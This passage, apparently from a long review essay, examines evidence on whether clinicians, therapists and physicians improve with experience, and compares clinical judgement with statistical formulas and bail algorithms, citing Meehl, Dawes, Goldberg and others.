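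The feedback clinicians do get can make their judgments seem more accurate than they are. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what they thought were individual personality sketches based on a test. All the sketches were identical, and the students rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. A patient who agrees with a psychologist's description may therefore be agreeing with something that is true of almost everyone.

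Memory makes this worse, because striking successes are easier to remember than ordinary failures. Garb's *Clinical Judgment and Decision Making* (2005) recounts a story the psychologist Caldwell told when he accepted an award. From a young woman's MMPI profile, he had predicted that she would have something like cigarette burns on her hands, where her father had tried to harden her against suffering. She did have the scars. Garb calls this remarkable but points out that Caldwell chose which experiences to tell. A psychologist who made 50 such guesses and got 49 wrong would still remember the correct one best.

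People can even remember patterns that were never there. In the 1960s, Loren and Jean Chapman showed undergraduates patients' drawings of people, each paired at random with a symptom. The students reported that suspicious patients tended to draw unusual eyes, which many clinicians also said they had noticed in their practices. Because the pairing was random, the pattern must have come from the students' own expectations. A psychologist with the same expectation could spend decades seeming to confirm it.

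Finally, treatment can prevent the outcome a clinician predicted, whereas the typhoid physician's examinations made his predictions come true. Suppose a psychologist thinks a patient is likely to attempt suicide and admits him to hospital. If he makes an attempt, she was right about the risk, and if he doesn't, the hospital may have prevented it. Both outcomes are compatible with her having judged well, so neither teaches her much. She could only learn from comparable patients whom she judged to be at risk but didn't admit, and there are few of those, for good reasons.

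### Are the experiments fair to clinicians?

Psychologists could reasonably object that nobody should diagnose brain damage from a single drawing test. Meyer and colleagues (2001) reviewed more than 125 meta-analyses and concluded that psychological tests are about as valid as medical ones. They recommend combining several methods of assessment, because different methods provide different information. They also warn that clinicians who rely only on interviews are prone to an incomplete understanding of their patients, so we can't assume that ordinary practice is always better informed than an experiment.

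Clinicians seem to perform better with richer information. In *A brief clinical neuropsychologic battery*, 150 patients took a two-hour set of tests, and two neuropsychologists classified them without knowing which groups they had been placed in based on other medical evidence. The neuropsychologists were 83% accurate at separating patients with no brain damage from those with definite or suspected damage, and 64% accurate at separating suspected from definite cases. When they sorted the patients with definite or suspected damage into eight diagnostic categories, they got 61% right, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But the study had no lay or student comparison group, and statistical classification did about as well, so it's unclear how much the clinicians' judgement added to the tests.

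The other objection is that even a small improvement matters. If experience raises accuracy from 65% to 66.2%, a health system that makes 10,000 diagnoses a year would get 120 more of them right. That is worth having, especially since clinicians gain experience by doing their jobs. But it is a weak reason to pay veterans much more, or to let them overrule junior colleagues who have better evidence.

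Ridley and Shaw-Ridley (2009), in *Clinical Judgment Accuracy*, took the meta-analysis as a "wake-up call" and urged psychologists to develop a comprehensive theory of how clinicians should form and examine their judgements. Such a theory might improve training, which seems to produce most of the gains. But unless clinicians also found out what happened to their patients, they would struggle to learn whether they were applying the theory well.

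## Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

In Leli and Filskov's study of brain damage, a formula easily beat the experienced clinicians. Psychologists had by then been running such comparisons for decades, largely because of Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

Meehl, a clinical psychologist, asked how people should combine information once somebody has collected it. They can do it in their heads, which researchers call clinical judgement whether the person is a psychologist, a loan officer or a court judge, or they can apply a statistical formula. A formula can include subjective information, such as an interviewer's impression that a prisoner seems hostile, scored from 1 to 5.

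Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making this comparison central to applied psychology and defending it against critics who thought the two methods were not really in competition.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate the book's two most important rules for a fair comparison. Both methods must use the same information, and researchers must not give the formula credit for fitting quirks of the cases they built it on. A formula with ten adjustable weights could match 12 patients almost perfectly by luck and then predict poorly for new patients.

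The rule about information matters because a parole interviewer, for example, may talk to a prisoner for an hour while the formula uses only the prisoner's record. If the interviewer predicts more accurately, he may be better at combining facts, or he may just have more of them. The result is clearer when the formula is more accurate, because the interviewer had more information. Dawes and colleagues list several studies in which the formula did better even though the clinicians had more information. They found none in which the clinicians had less information than the formula.

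### How often formulas win

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. If a clinician got 65% of cases right, a formula would get 72% right, or 75% if the 10% refers to percentage points. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equally accurate.

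The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were. It was larger when the information included a clinical interview, which is a problem for professions that rely on interviews. Perhaps clinicians give too much weight to a vivid conversation.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies from 56 years of research and found formulas somewhat more accurate than clinical judgement. The advantage was 13% in the most rigorous studies. It was 17% for predictions of violence or crime, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

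The 13% probably doesn't mean 13 more correct predictions in every 100. Spengler worked on both this analysis and the one about experience, where "almost 13%" stood for an effect size of 0.12. If the figure means the same thing here, the formulas' advantage over clinicians is about as small as that of more experienced clinicians over less experienced ones. But a formula takes almost no time to use, whereas experience takes years to gain, so there is reason to use the formula even if it is only as accurate as a clinician.

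Doctors do better against formulas than psychologists do. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The specialist had information the system lacked, from examining the patients and taking their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors. Researchers who reviewed the few direct comparisons in medical diagnosis found that formulas were rarely superior. They thought the differences probably arose because doctors and formulas set different thresholds, so one missed fewer sick people and the other raised fewer false alarms.

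### Why a formula wins

Suppose a psychologist judges 200 patients from 11 test scores each. A statistician can split her judgements into three parts: what a weighted sum of the scores would reproduce, random variation such as a harsher rating late on a Friday, and a stable remainder, which might be her intuition about unusual combinations of scores. Dawes and colleagues report that in studies of this kind only the weighted sum was related to the truth. If so, a formula that keeps the weighted sum and drops the rest loses nothing of value, and it gives the same answer every time.

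People are much better at noticing and measuring the right things than at combining them. Einhorn's 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, shows this clearly. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy, as well as the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the features modestly predicted survival.

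Quantities of different kinds are hard to add up. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asks readers to compare two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance test score of 750 and a college grade average of 3.3, the other with a score of 680 and an average of 3.7. Most people agree that a high score can make up for low grades, but few know how many test points equal one grade point.

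Dawes's answer was to convert each measure to a common scale and add the results with equal weights. In an invented example, suppose the average applicant scores 650 on the test and has grades of 3.5, with standard deviations of 50 points and 0.2. The first applicant is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 1.0. The second is 0.6 above on the test and one above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher.

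Doubling the weight on the test would reverse the order, to 3.0 against 2.2. But across a whole pool of applicants, the exact weights matter less than they do in this close case. If the two measures are uncorrelated, totals that count the test double have a correlation of 0.80 with totals that count grades double. If the measures have a correlation of 0.5, which is more typical of test scores and grades, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

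Adding up weak predictors can also produce a fairly strong one. If three measures each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their equally weighted sum correlates at about 0.44 with the outcome. Dawes applied the method to marriage by subtracting how often couples argued from how often they made love. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated at 0.40 with how happy they rated their relationship, although neither frequency alone had a significant correlation.

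### A judge who loses to a model of himself

Researchers can also build a formula from a judge's own decisions, without using any outcomes. They find the weights that best reproduce those decisions, then apply those weights consistently. Dawes calls this bootstrapping. In an invented example, a loan officer named Gus predicts what percentage of the loan each of eight applicants will repay.

| Income and credit record | Gus's predictions | Model of Gus | Actually repaid |
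|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 90, 70 | 80, 80 | 90, 70 |
| High income, poor record | 75, 45 | 60, 60 | 70, 50 |
| Low income, clean record | 45, 75 | 60, 60 | 70, 50 |
| Low income, poor record | 50, 30 | 40, 40 | 30, 50 |

Gus starts each applicant at 40 points and, on average, adds 20 for a high income and 20 for a clean record. The model applies these averages to every applicant. Gus's predictions correlate at 0.61 with what the applicants repaid, and the model's correlate at 0.82. The model's scoring rule came entirely from Gus, but his predictions for similar applicants varied by up to 30 points, and this variation was unrelated to who repaid.

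Dawes collected real examples. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome, averaged over the judges.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
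| Students' grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row. The "random weights" column gives the results of formulas whose weights Dawes and a colleague drew at random, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against. These formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. So the judges' valuable knowledge was mostly about whether each measure was a good or bad sign, and most novices would know that good grades are a good sign.

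Fitted weights can beat equal weights when there is enough data to estimate them well. In the study of psychosis, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, the best-fitting formula clearly beat equal weights. Dawes suggests that a formula needs at least 15 or 20 cases per measure before fitted weights are worth using. The committee's 0.19 in the bottom row is based on only 23 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56.

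Dawes found little sign that averages were hiding a few brilliant judges. Of the 29 clinical psychologists, five beat a formula with equal weights and none beat the best-fitting formula. In another study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while predictions based on dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities were right 80% of the time. Nine officers beat that ratio and three tied with it. The officers at first beat the models of their own judgements, which were right 72% of the time. After Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial figures and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

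All the correlations in the table are still fairly low. A dean considering a formula for graduate admissions complained that its predictions correlated only 0.4 with later ratings and the committee's 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest. Much of what happens to a 20-year-old in later years depends on luck, so the best possible predictions may not be much more accurate than the formula's or the committee's.

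### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always goes, but anybody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Formulas can't include every rare event, so people should sometimes overrule them.

It is hard to know when to override a formula. For a yes-or-no prediction, overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a formula is right 70% of the time and a clinician overrides it in 10 cases out of 100. If she chooses those cases no better than at random, she will on average lose seven correct predictions and gain three, and total accuracy will fall to 66%. She needs to find cases where the formula is much less reliable than usual, such as when someone it predicts will go to the cinema has just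 broken a leg.

In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues cite, people overrode formulas too often. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, but their judgements were still less accurate than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award, after telling them, correctly, that the player on the higher-placed team won 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than the baseball experts, apparently because they used the rule more often. Neither group averaged the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following the rule.

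Seeing a formula make an obvious mistake can also discourage people from using it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors. But any formula that is right 70% of the time will make some obvious errors. The clinicians who replaced it would probably make more errors overall, though perhaps less embarrassing ones.

Critics also worry that formulas are rigid, since the signs that predict success today may not do so in ten years. Dawes and colleagues point out that people can update a formula systematically whenever new outcomes arrive, whereas clinicians rarely learn what happened to their patients. In one of their examples, a statistician estimated the best weights for predicting students' grades at each of 82 law schools, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all the schools. The adjusted weights generally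 predicted the next students' grades better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights for all the schools.

### Structured professional judgement

Forensic psychologists, who assess how likely offenders are to reoffend, have tried to keep some of the benefits of both methods. In what they call structured professional judgement, an assessor scores a person on a fixed list of risk factors. A formula would combine the scores mathematically, but here they help the clinician decide whether the person is high, medium or low risk (*Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*).

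Adding the clinician's decision at the end seems to make little difference. Chevalier (2017) compared clinicians' final ratings with the simple totals in 69 samples totalling 10,871 people. The comparison used the AUC, the probability that a random person who reoffends scores higher than a random person who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The final ratings had an average AUC of 0.701 and the totals 0.698. The two differed significantly in only eight samples.

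Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. They found that total scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This held across populations and settings, and when they allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

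Doing better than unstructured judgement is a low standard, however. Ryland and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies of the tools that police officers use, covering more than 256,000 people in nine countries. The average AUC was 0.67, and for violence between intimate partners it was 0.64. Developers reported notably better results for their own tools than independent researchers did. The true figures are therefore probably lower, and a police force should be wary of a tool that only its developers have tested.

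### What a parole board never sees

Dawes and colleagues give the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer questioned each prisoner and made a recommendation to the parole board. Between October 1977 and May 1978 the board made 743 decisions. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one, and granted parole in 84.7%. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects on supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault.

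Within a year, the board counted about 25% of the released prisoners as failures, for reasons such as absconding or a new arrest. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted which prisoners would fail, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, although the interviewers had seen all of that information.

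Among parolees who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime. But a history of heroin use alone had a correlation of 0.45.

The interviewers could reply that researchers tested them only on the 629 prisoners who were released. The board refused parole to about 114 others, and nobody knows what those prisoners would have done if released. If they were the most dangerous ones, the interviewers did their main job well, but a correlation among the 629 can't show it.

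This is the problem of selective labels, in which researchers see outcomes only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. It also affects admissions, hiring and lending. A related problem occurs on psychiatric wards, where staff may prevent the violence they predict. In a study of one ward, a formula predicted violence better than clinicians did, perhaps because the staff took precautions with the patients who worried them. Even if that explains the result, the clinicians' training may not have helped much, because untrained high school students made the same judgements.

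Dawes and colleagues reject such objections because critics need a new excuse for each study and offer no data for any of them. That is a good answer to unrelated excuses, but selective labels need a better one because this single mechanism could bias many of the studies in the same direction.

Murray and Thomson, in *Clinical judgement in violence risk assessment*, object that assessing how dangerous someone is differs from predicting whether that person will commit another violent crime. This is partly right, since a clinician may call a man dangerous because he would be dangerous without treatment. But when a court uses the assessment to decide whether to release him, its accuracy as a prediction matters.

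### Bail

Research on bail has gone furthest towards solving the selective labels problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied New York City judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. State law required the judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm, in effect a very flexible formula, to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

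Simply comparing the algorithm's choices with the judges' would not have worked, because nobody knew whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court if released. A judge might also have jailed people for good reasons that were not in the data, such as how they behaved in court. In that case the jailed defendants would be riskier than released defendants with identical files, and the algorithm would underestimate their risk.

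Some judges were more lenient than others, and defendants were assigned to them more or less by chance. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom fail to return to court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, 14 of whom fail to return. The researchers can have the algorithm choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and count how many of the ten failed to return, because they know what all 90 did. If eight of the ten failed to return, the algorithm would have released 80 people, as many as the strict judge, with ten failures instead of 14.

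The algorithm beat the judges in this kind of test. In a simulation, it was estimated to reduce crime, which in the main analysis meant failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or to reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These are upper estimates that depend on some assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. The judges might also have cared about other things, such as violence or racial fairness, but the algorithm could reduce every category of crime and racial disparities at the same time in the simulation.

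In real courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. This may be partly why the benefits are less certain in practice than in simulations. A pooled analysis of studies of courts that adopted risk tools found small falls in both incarceration and reoffending, but neither fall was statistically significant without the studies at high risk of bias.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations, using methods that account for selective labels. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The rest beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

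The successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to very striking events, so they seem to have been identifying real exceptions. A court could in principle let only these judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to record how each judge's overrides turned out.

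## Psychotherapists: patient outcomes over a career

Psychologists who make diagnoses or predict violence rarely learn whether they were right, but psychotherapists can track a patient's distress from week to week, at least in clinics where patients fill in a questionnaire before every session. If frequent feedback were enough to build skill, these therapists should improve with experience.

The average person who gets psychotherapy ends up better off than 80% of people who get no treatment, according to *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Miller, Hubble and Chow, 2018). But therapists may not help their patients any more in their tenth year of practice than in their first.

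### Why comparing junior and senior therapists misleads

Most research on this question has been cross-sectional, comparing therapists with different amounts of experience at one point in time. Stein and Lambert combined such studies in 1995 and found that more experienced therapists had slightly better outcomes and fewer dropouts. More recent comparisons have generally found no advantage.

Neither result shows whether therapists improve. Suppose a clinic records the percentage of each therapist's patients who recover. The numbers are invented.

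| Therapist | 2006 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana, joined in 2006 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Ivan, joined in 2016 | – | 55% | 60% |
| Jill, joined in 2026 | – | – | 60% |

Hana and Ivan each gain five points a decade, but training has also improved, so each newcomer starts five points higher than the last. Anyone who compares the three therapists in 2026 will wrongly conclude that 20 years of experience does not improve outcomes.

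It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake attrition for improvement. As with clinicians who make diagnoses, veterans will look better if the least capable therapists quit early, even if nobody has improved.

Studies that follow the same therapists over time avoid both errors.

### Following 170 therapists

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) was apparently the first large study of this kind. (The lead author is Simon Goldberg, not the Lewis Goldberg who tested psychologists on drawings.) It used 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large US university, covering 6,591 patients and 170 therapists, some of them still in training. The records spanned an average of 4.73 years per therapist, and nearly 18 years for the longest-serving.

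Patients filled in the Outcome Questionnaire-45 before each session. It has 45 items, such as "I feel no interest in things", and a higher total means more distress. The researchers included only patients who started in the clinical range and came at least three times. They calculated each patient's effect size (d) by subtracting the last score from the first and dividing by the standard deviation. The average patient improved by 17 points, or a d of 0.94. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without therapy, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst, but this should apply about equally to a therapist's early and later patients.

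With each year of experience, the average d fell by 0.012 (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021), or about a fifth of a point on the questionnaire. The researchers translate this as one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients. After ten years at that rate, the average patient would improve by 15 points instead of 17. No therapist or patient would notice a decline this slow, but the interval rules out an average improvement in therapists' results at this centre.

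Therapists did get better at keeping their patients. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% per year of the therapist's experience. The original article described the coding of this outcome backwards, with 0 for patients who left early and 1 for the rest, which would have reversed the meaning of the finding. *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) swaps the two codes in the description and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

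Some therapists seem to have improved. When each therapist's outcomes were given a separate trend line, 67 of the 170 lines (39%) sloped upwards. But half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, so luck strongly affects these lines. The steepest ones imply yearly changes in d of −5.57 and +4.60, which are implausible when the average patient's total improvement is 0.94. If no therapist had changed, about half the lines would still have sloped upwards by chance.

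The researchers' main model allows for this noise. Its estimates imply that therapists' true yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.017 around the average of −0.012. If those changes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the therapists improved, and few of them gained more than 0.02 a year.

Goldberg and colleagues mention a 20-year survey of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, most of whom felt that they were developing professionally throughout their careers. Some of them may have been right, since the survey included more experienced therapists in more varied settings than Goldberg's study did. But therapists tend to overestimate their effectiveness and often fail to notice when a patient is getting worse.

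### A German replication and newer studies

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?*, repeated the analysis in Germany with data on 241 therapists and about 3,400 patients. They found largely no association between experience and outcome. The average d fell by only 0.03 for every 100 patients a therapist had treated, compared with 0.20 at the American centre.

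FORRT, an academic network that keeps an atlas of replications, counts the German study as a successful replication. It supports the claim that therapists don't improve on average, but not the claim that they get worse. Before it appeared, Miller, Hubble and Chow had compared therapists' careers to a slow leak from a balloon, which now looks too pessimistic.

Results are similar for online treatment. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* covers trials of an online programme for people with symptoms of depression. In one trial, patients improved 0.58 points less on a 27-point depression scale for every 100 clients their therapist had already treated. In another, the difference was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero.

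More specific skills don't clearly grow either. Coneys, Toomey and colleagues (2025), in *Do therapists become more culturally humble with experience?*, found that the changes in cultural humility linked to a therapist's clients during treatment were no larger later in the therapist's career. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, therapists who had practised that therapy for longer scored, if anything, lower in standardised role-plays. The correlation was −0.33, but with only 29 therapists, the true correlation could be close to zero.

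### Could the studies be hiding real improvement?

The American centre mostly assigned patients to whichever therapist had a free slot, regardless of how ill they were, so senior staff probably weren't given harder cases that would hide growing skill. The decline also remained when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for patients' initial distress, the length of treatment and the size of each therapist's caseload.

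Changes in the students over those 18 years are harder to rule out. If the students who came to the centre grew harder to treat, the therapists would seem to get worse with experience. Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that counselling centres have been seeing more seriously distressed students, and a questionnaire score at the first visit can't capture everything that makes a patient difficult. This could well explain the slight decline, but the trend would have to be strong to hide a large improvement, and it would have to be present in Germany too.

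Individual patients' scores on the questionnaire are also noisy. When people fill it in twice, three weeks apart, their two scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Most of that noise averages out over thousands of patients. More seriously, the questionnaire may miss what therapists learn. The centre saw few people with severe mental illness, so a therapist who had learned to treat a wider range of patients would have had little chance to show it.

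Therapists may also do most of their learning before such studies begin. Those in the American records had started graduate school, on average, about five years before their first recorded patient. Goldberg and colleagues found no significant sign that earlier experience affected the trend, but trainees in their first months may still learn quickly. In a study of 23 trainees, patients rated their relationships with the trainees more highly as training went on, but the improvement in patients' symptoms did not increase.

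### Therapists differ, but not because of their years of work

In 1974 the researcher David Ricks examined how a group of highly disturbed adolescents treated at a child guidance centre had fared as adults. One therapist's patients had done so much better than the others that researchers still use the children's nickname for him, "Supershrink".

Later research confirms that therapists differ, though usually by less than the nickname implies. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 20 studies, with 3,743 therapists and 123,039 patients, in which the therapist accounted for an average of 5% of the variation in outcomes, ranging from 0.2% to 29% across studies. At Goldberg's centre the share was about 1%.

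The differences between therapists are larger than these percentages suggest. If therapists account for 5% of the variation, the standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, or about 22% of the standard deviation between patients. A patient whose therapist is one standard deviation better than average can expect to end up nearly half a patient-level standard deviation ahead of one whose therapist is one below. With a share of 1%, the gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, which at Goldberg's centre means an improvement of about 19 points with the better therapist and 15 with the worse one.

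Therapists affect outcomes less when a program delivers much of the treatment. Feliciano and colleagues studied 44 therapists who supported 8,145 clients through a standard set of online lessons. Differences between therapists explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much clients' anxiety and depression changed. In *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting*, which covered 91 therapists, the share ranged from zero for stress to 2.9% for anxiety.

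*Predicting treatment success and failure using routine outcome data* (2025) reports a much larger gap between therapists. Patients of those in the top quarter had improved as much by the second session as patients of those in the bottom quarter had by the tenth. Sorting therapists by their results tends to exaggerate such gaps, because some reach the top or bottom group partly by luck.

Experience doesn't seem to separate good therapists from bad ones. Feliciano and colleagues describe a 2006 study of 71 therapists and 6,499 clients in which the therapist's gender, experience, type of training and theoretical approach did not explain outcomes. In Goldberg's data, a therapist one standard deviation above average had an effect size (d) about 0.11 higher than the average therapist. That difference is roughly nine times the yearly change from experience, which was a decline.

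Therapists may stop improving partly because there is a limit to how much they can affect outcomes, most of the variation in which comes from other things. Raising every therapist at Goldberg's centre to one standard deviation above the current average would add about two points to the average patient's 17-point improvement. But the average therapist still gets worse results than some colleagues, so this limit can't fully explain why experience doesn't help.

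### What supervision adds

Therapists in the United States typically need about 3,000 hours of supervised work before they can practise independently. Miller, Hubble and Chow cite the psychologist Edward Watkins, who concluded in a 2011 review of a century of research that researchers were no more able to say that supervision helps patients than they had been 30 years earlier.

In a study of 6,521 clients whose 175 therapists worked under 23 supervisors, which supervisor a therapist had made little difference to client outcomes. *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, an attempt to replicate that study, found that the supervisor's degree and experience made little difference either. But all these therapists had a supervisor, so the supervisors could be about equally useful because they all help or because none of them does. Only a comparison with unsupervised therapists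 could settle this, and few clinics would want to let beginners treat patients without supervision.

### An agency where therapists improved

Therapists at the American centre Goldberg studied could look up their patients' scores at any time and use them as they saw fit. Scores show whether a patient is getting better but not why, since a student's distress may fall because exams are over. They also don't show whether a different approach would have worked better, so a therapist can see new scores every week and still learn little from them.

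Another agency used the same kind of information much more deliberately. According to an article by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Bruce Wampold for the Society of Clinical Psychology, supervisors there routinely reviewed clients' outcomes with therapists. Every two weeks, staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss clients who weren't improving and choose particular skills to practise, such as building a better working relationship with a client. Skillsetter's *Why therapists don't improve* identifies the agency as the Calgary Counseling Centre in Canada.

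Outcomes at the agency improved slightly but significantly over seven years, both overall and for individual therapists. The researchers found no sign that the agency had hired better therapists or lost weaker ones. Following individuals is meant to prevent such staff changes from being mistaken for improvement by the therapists themselves.

The agency had no comparison group, however, and Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Wampold themselves call their work a single case study. If the agency's clients became easier to treat over the seven years, its therapists would have seemed to improve, just as harder clients could have made the American therapists seem to decline. The agency also introduced the reviews, the consultant and the practice together, so nobody can tell which made the difference. And when supervisors pay close attention to a questionnaire, therapists may focus on what it measures.

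Miller, Hubble and Chow see the agency's results as evidence for "deliberate practice", meaning focused work on specific weaknesses with a coach and immediate feedback. They also cite a study in which the most effective quarter of therapists had spent 2.8 times as many hours on such practice early in their careers as the others, though better therapists may simply be keener to practise. The three advocate the method, and Chow and Miller have designed an assessment tool for it, but all three acknowledge that none of the large randomised trials under way in 2013 had been completed by 2018.

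Chow has since described a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan of 45 trainees and their 192 clients at a university clinic. Supervision there was unusually intensive, with weekly meetings and reviews of session recordings, and clients averaged about 60 sessions. Clients' distress fell as their therapists gained hours of experience, with an effect size of 0.31. But the link between experience and improvement was no stronger for a trainee's later clients than for earlier ones. Chow thinks the trainees learned to help the particular clients they discussed with their supervisors but did not become better therapists in general.

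A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that clients feel better after more therapy, since a trainee's hours add up while each client is in treatment. Chow suggests following such trainees for three years after their training ends, when nobody is reviewing their recordings, and checking whether their new clients do better than their old ones.

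## Physicians: age, experience and quality of care

Physicians appear on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions with real skill and one of professions without it. They clearly outperform people with no medical training, so researchers compare recently trained physicians with more experienced ones to see whether physicians improve in the years after they qualify.

A physician who learns nothing after graduating also falls behind as the best treatments change, whereas a therapist who does the same might be as good in her twentieth year as in her first.

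### Decline with years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected studies from 1966 to mid-2004 that related the quality of doctors' work to their age or years in practice. They found 59 articles with 62 evaluations. Some tested doctors' knowledge, some checked whether doctors followed accepted standards of care, and a few looked at what happened to patients. The table shows how many evaluations found each pattern of change in performance as years in practice rose.

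| What researchers measured | Evaluations | Fell on every measure | Fell on some measures | No clear relationship | Rose, then fell | Rose on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Treatment | 19 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient outcomes | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 32 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

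Performance fell on at least some measures in 45 of the 62 evaluations (73%). The true share is probably lower, because researchers who found no relationship may not have published their results. But journals that preferred clear results would presumably have published clear improvements too, and only two evaluations found improvements.

The counts don't measure the size of the declines, which varied a lot. In a survey of 565 primary care doctors, 72% of the younger ones said they fully followed the American Cancer Society's advice on mammograms, compared with 49% of those over about 50. Among 289 specialists in internal medicine, the correlation between exam score and years since certification was about −0.3, weak enough that many long-certified doctors would outscore many newly certified ones.

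The evidence on patient outcomes is thinner. The study that Choudhry and colleagues considered strongest covered 39,007 people with heart attacks and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated. If that is a relative increase, and 10% of a new graduate's patients die, about 11% would die under a doctor who graduated 20 years earlier. The standard error was 0.27%, so the yearly increase could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1%.

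Most of the other studies measured whether doctors followed guidelines, which probably favours those who learned the current guidelines in medical school. Older doctors may be better at diagnosing complicated cases, but Choudhry and colleagues found no rigorous tests of this. Older doctors may also be better at comforting frightened patients. Some studies found that their patients were more satisfied, and others did not.

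Many of the studies could also have missed improvement early in a career. In a study of 454 physicians in Hawaii, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave more appropriate care than those with fewer or more years. Comparing doctors in their thirties with doctors in their sixties would miss such a peak.

Recent survey results are still mixed. In *Assessing Physicians' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Cervical Cancer Prevention*, a survey in Lahore, good practice was most common among physicians with one to five years of experience, at 65%. In *Knowledge and Treatment of Asymptomatic Hyperuricemia Versus Gout Among Physicians*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, scores for good practice rose with age and experience. Both surveys relied on what doctors said they did, and each covered a narrow topic.

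### Hospital doctors and the luck of the shift

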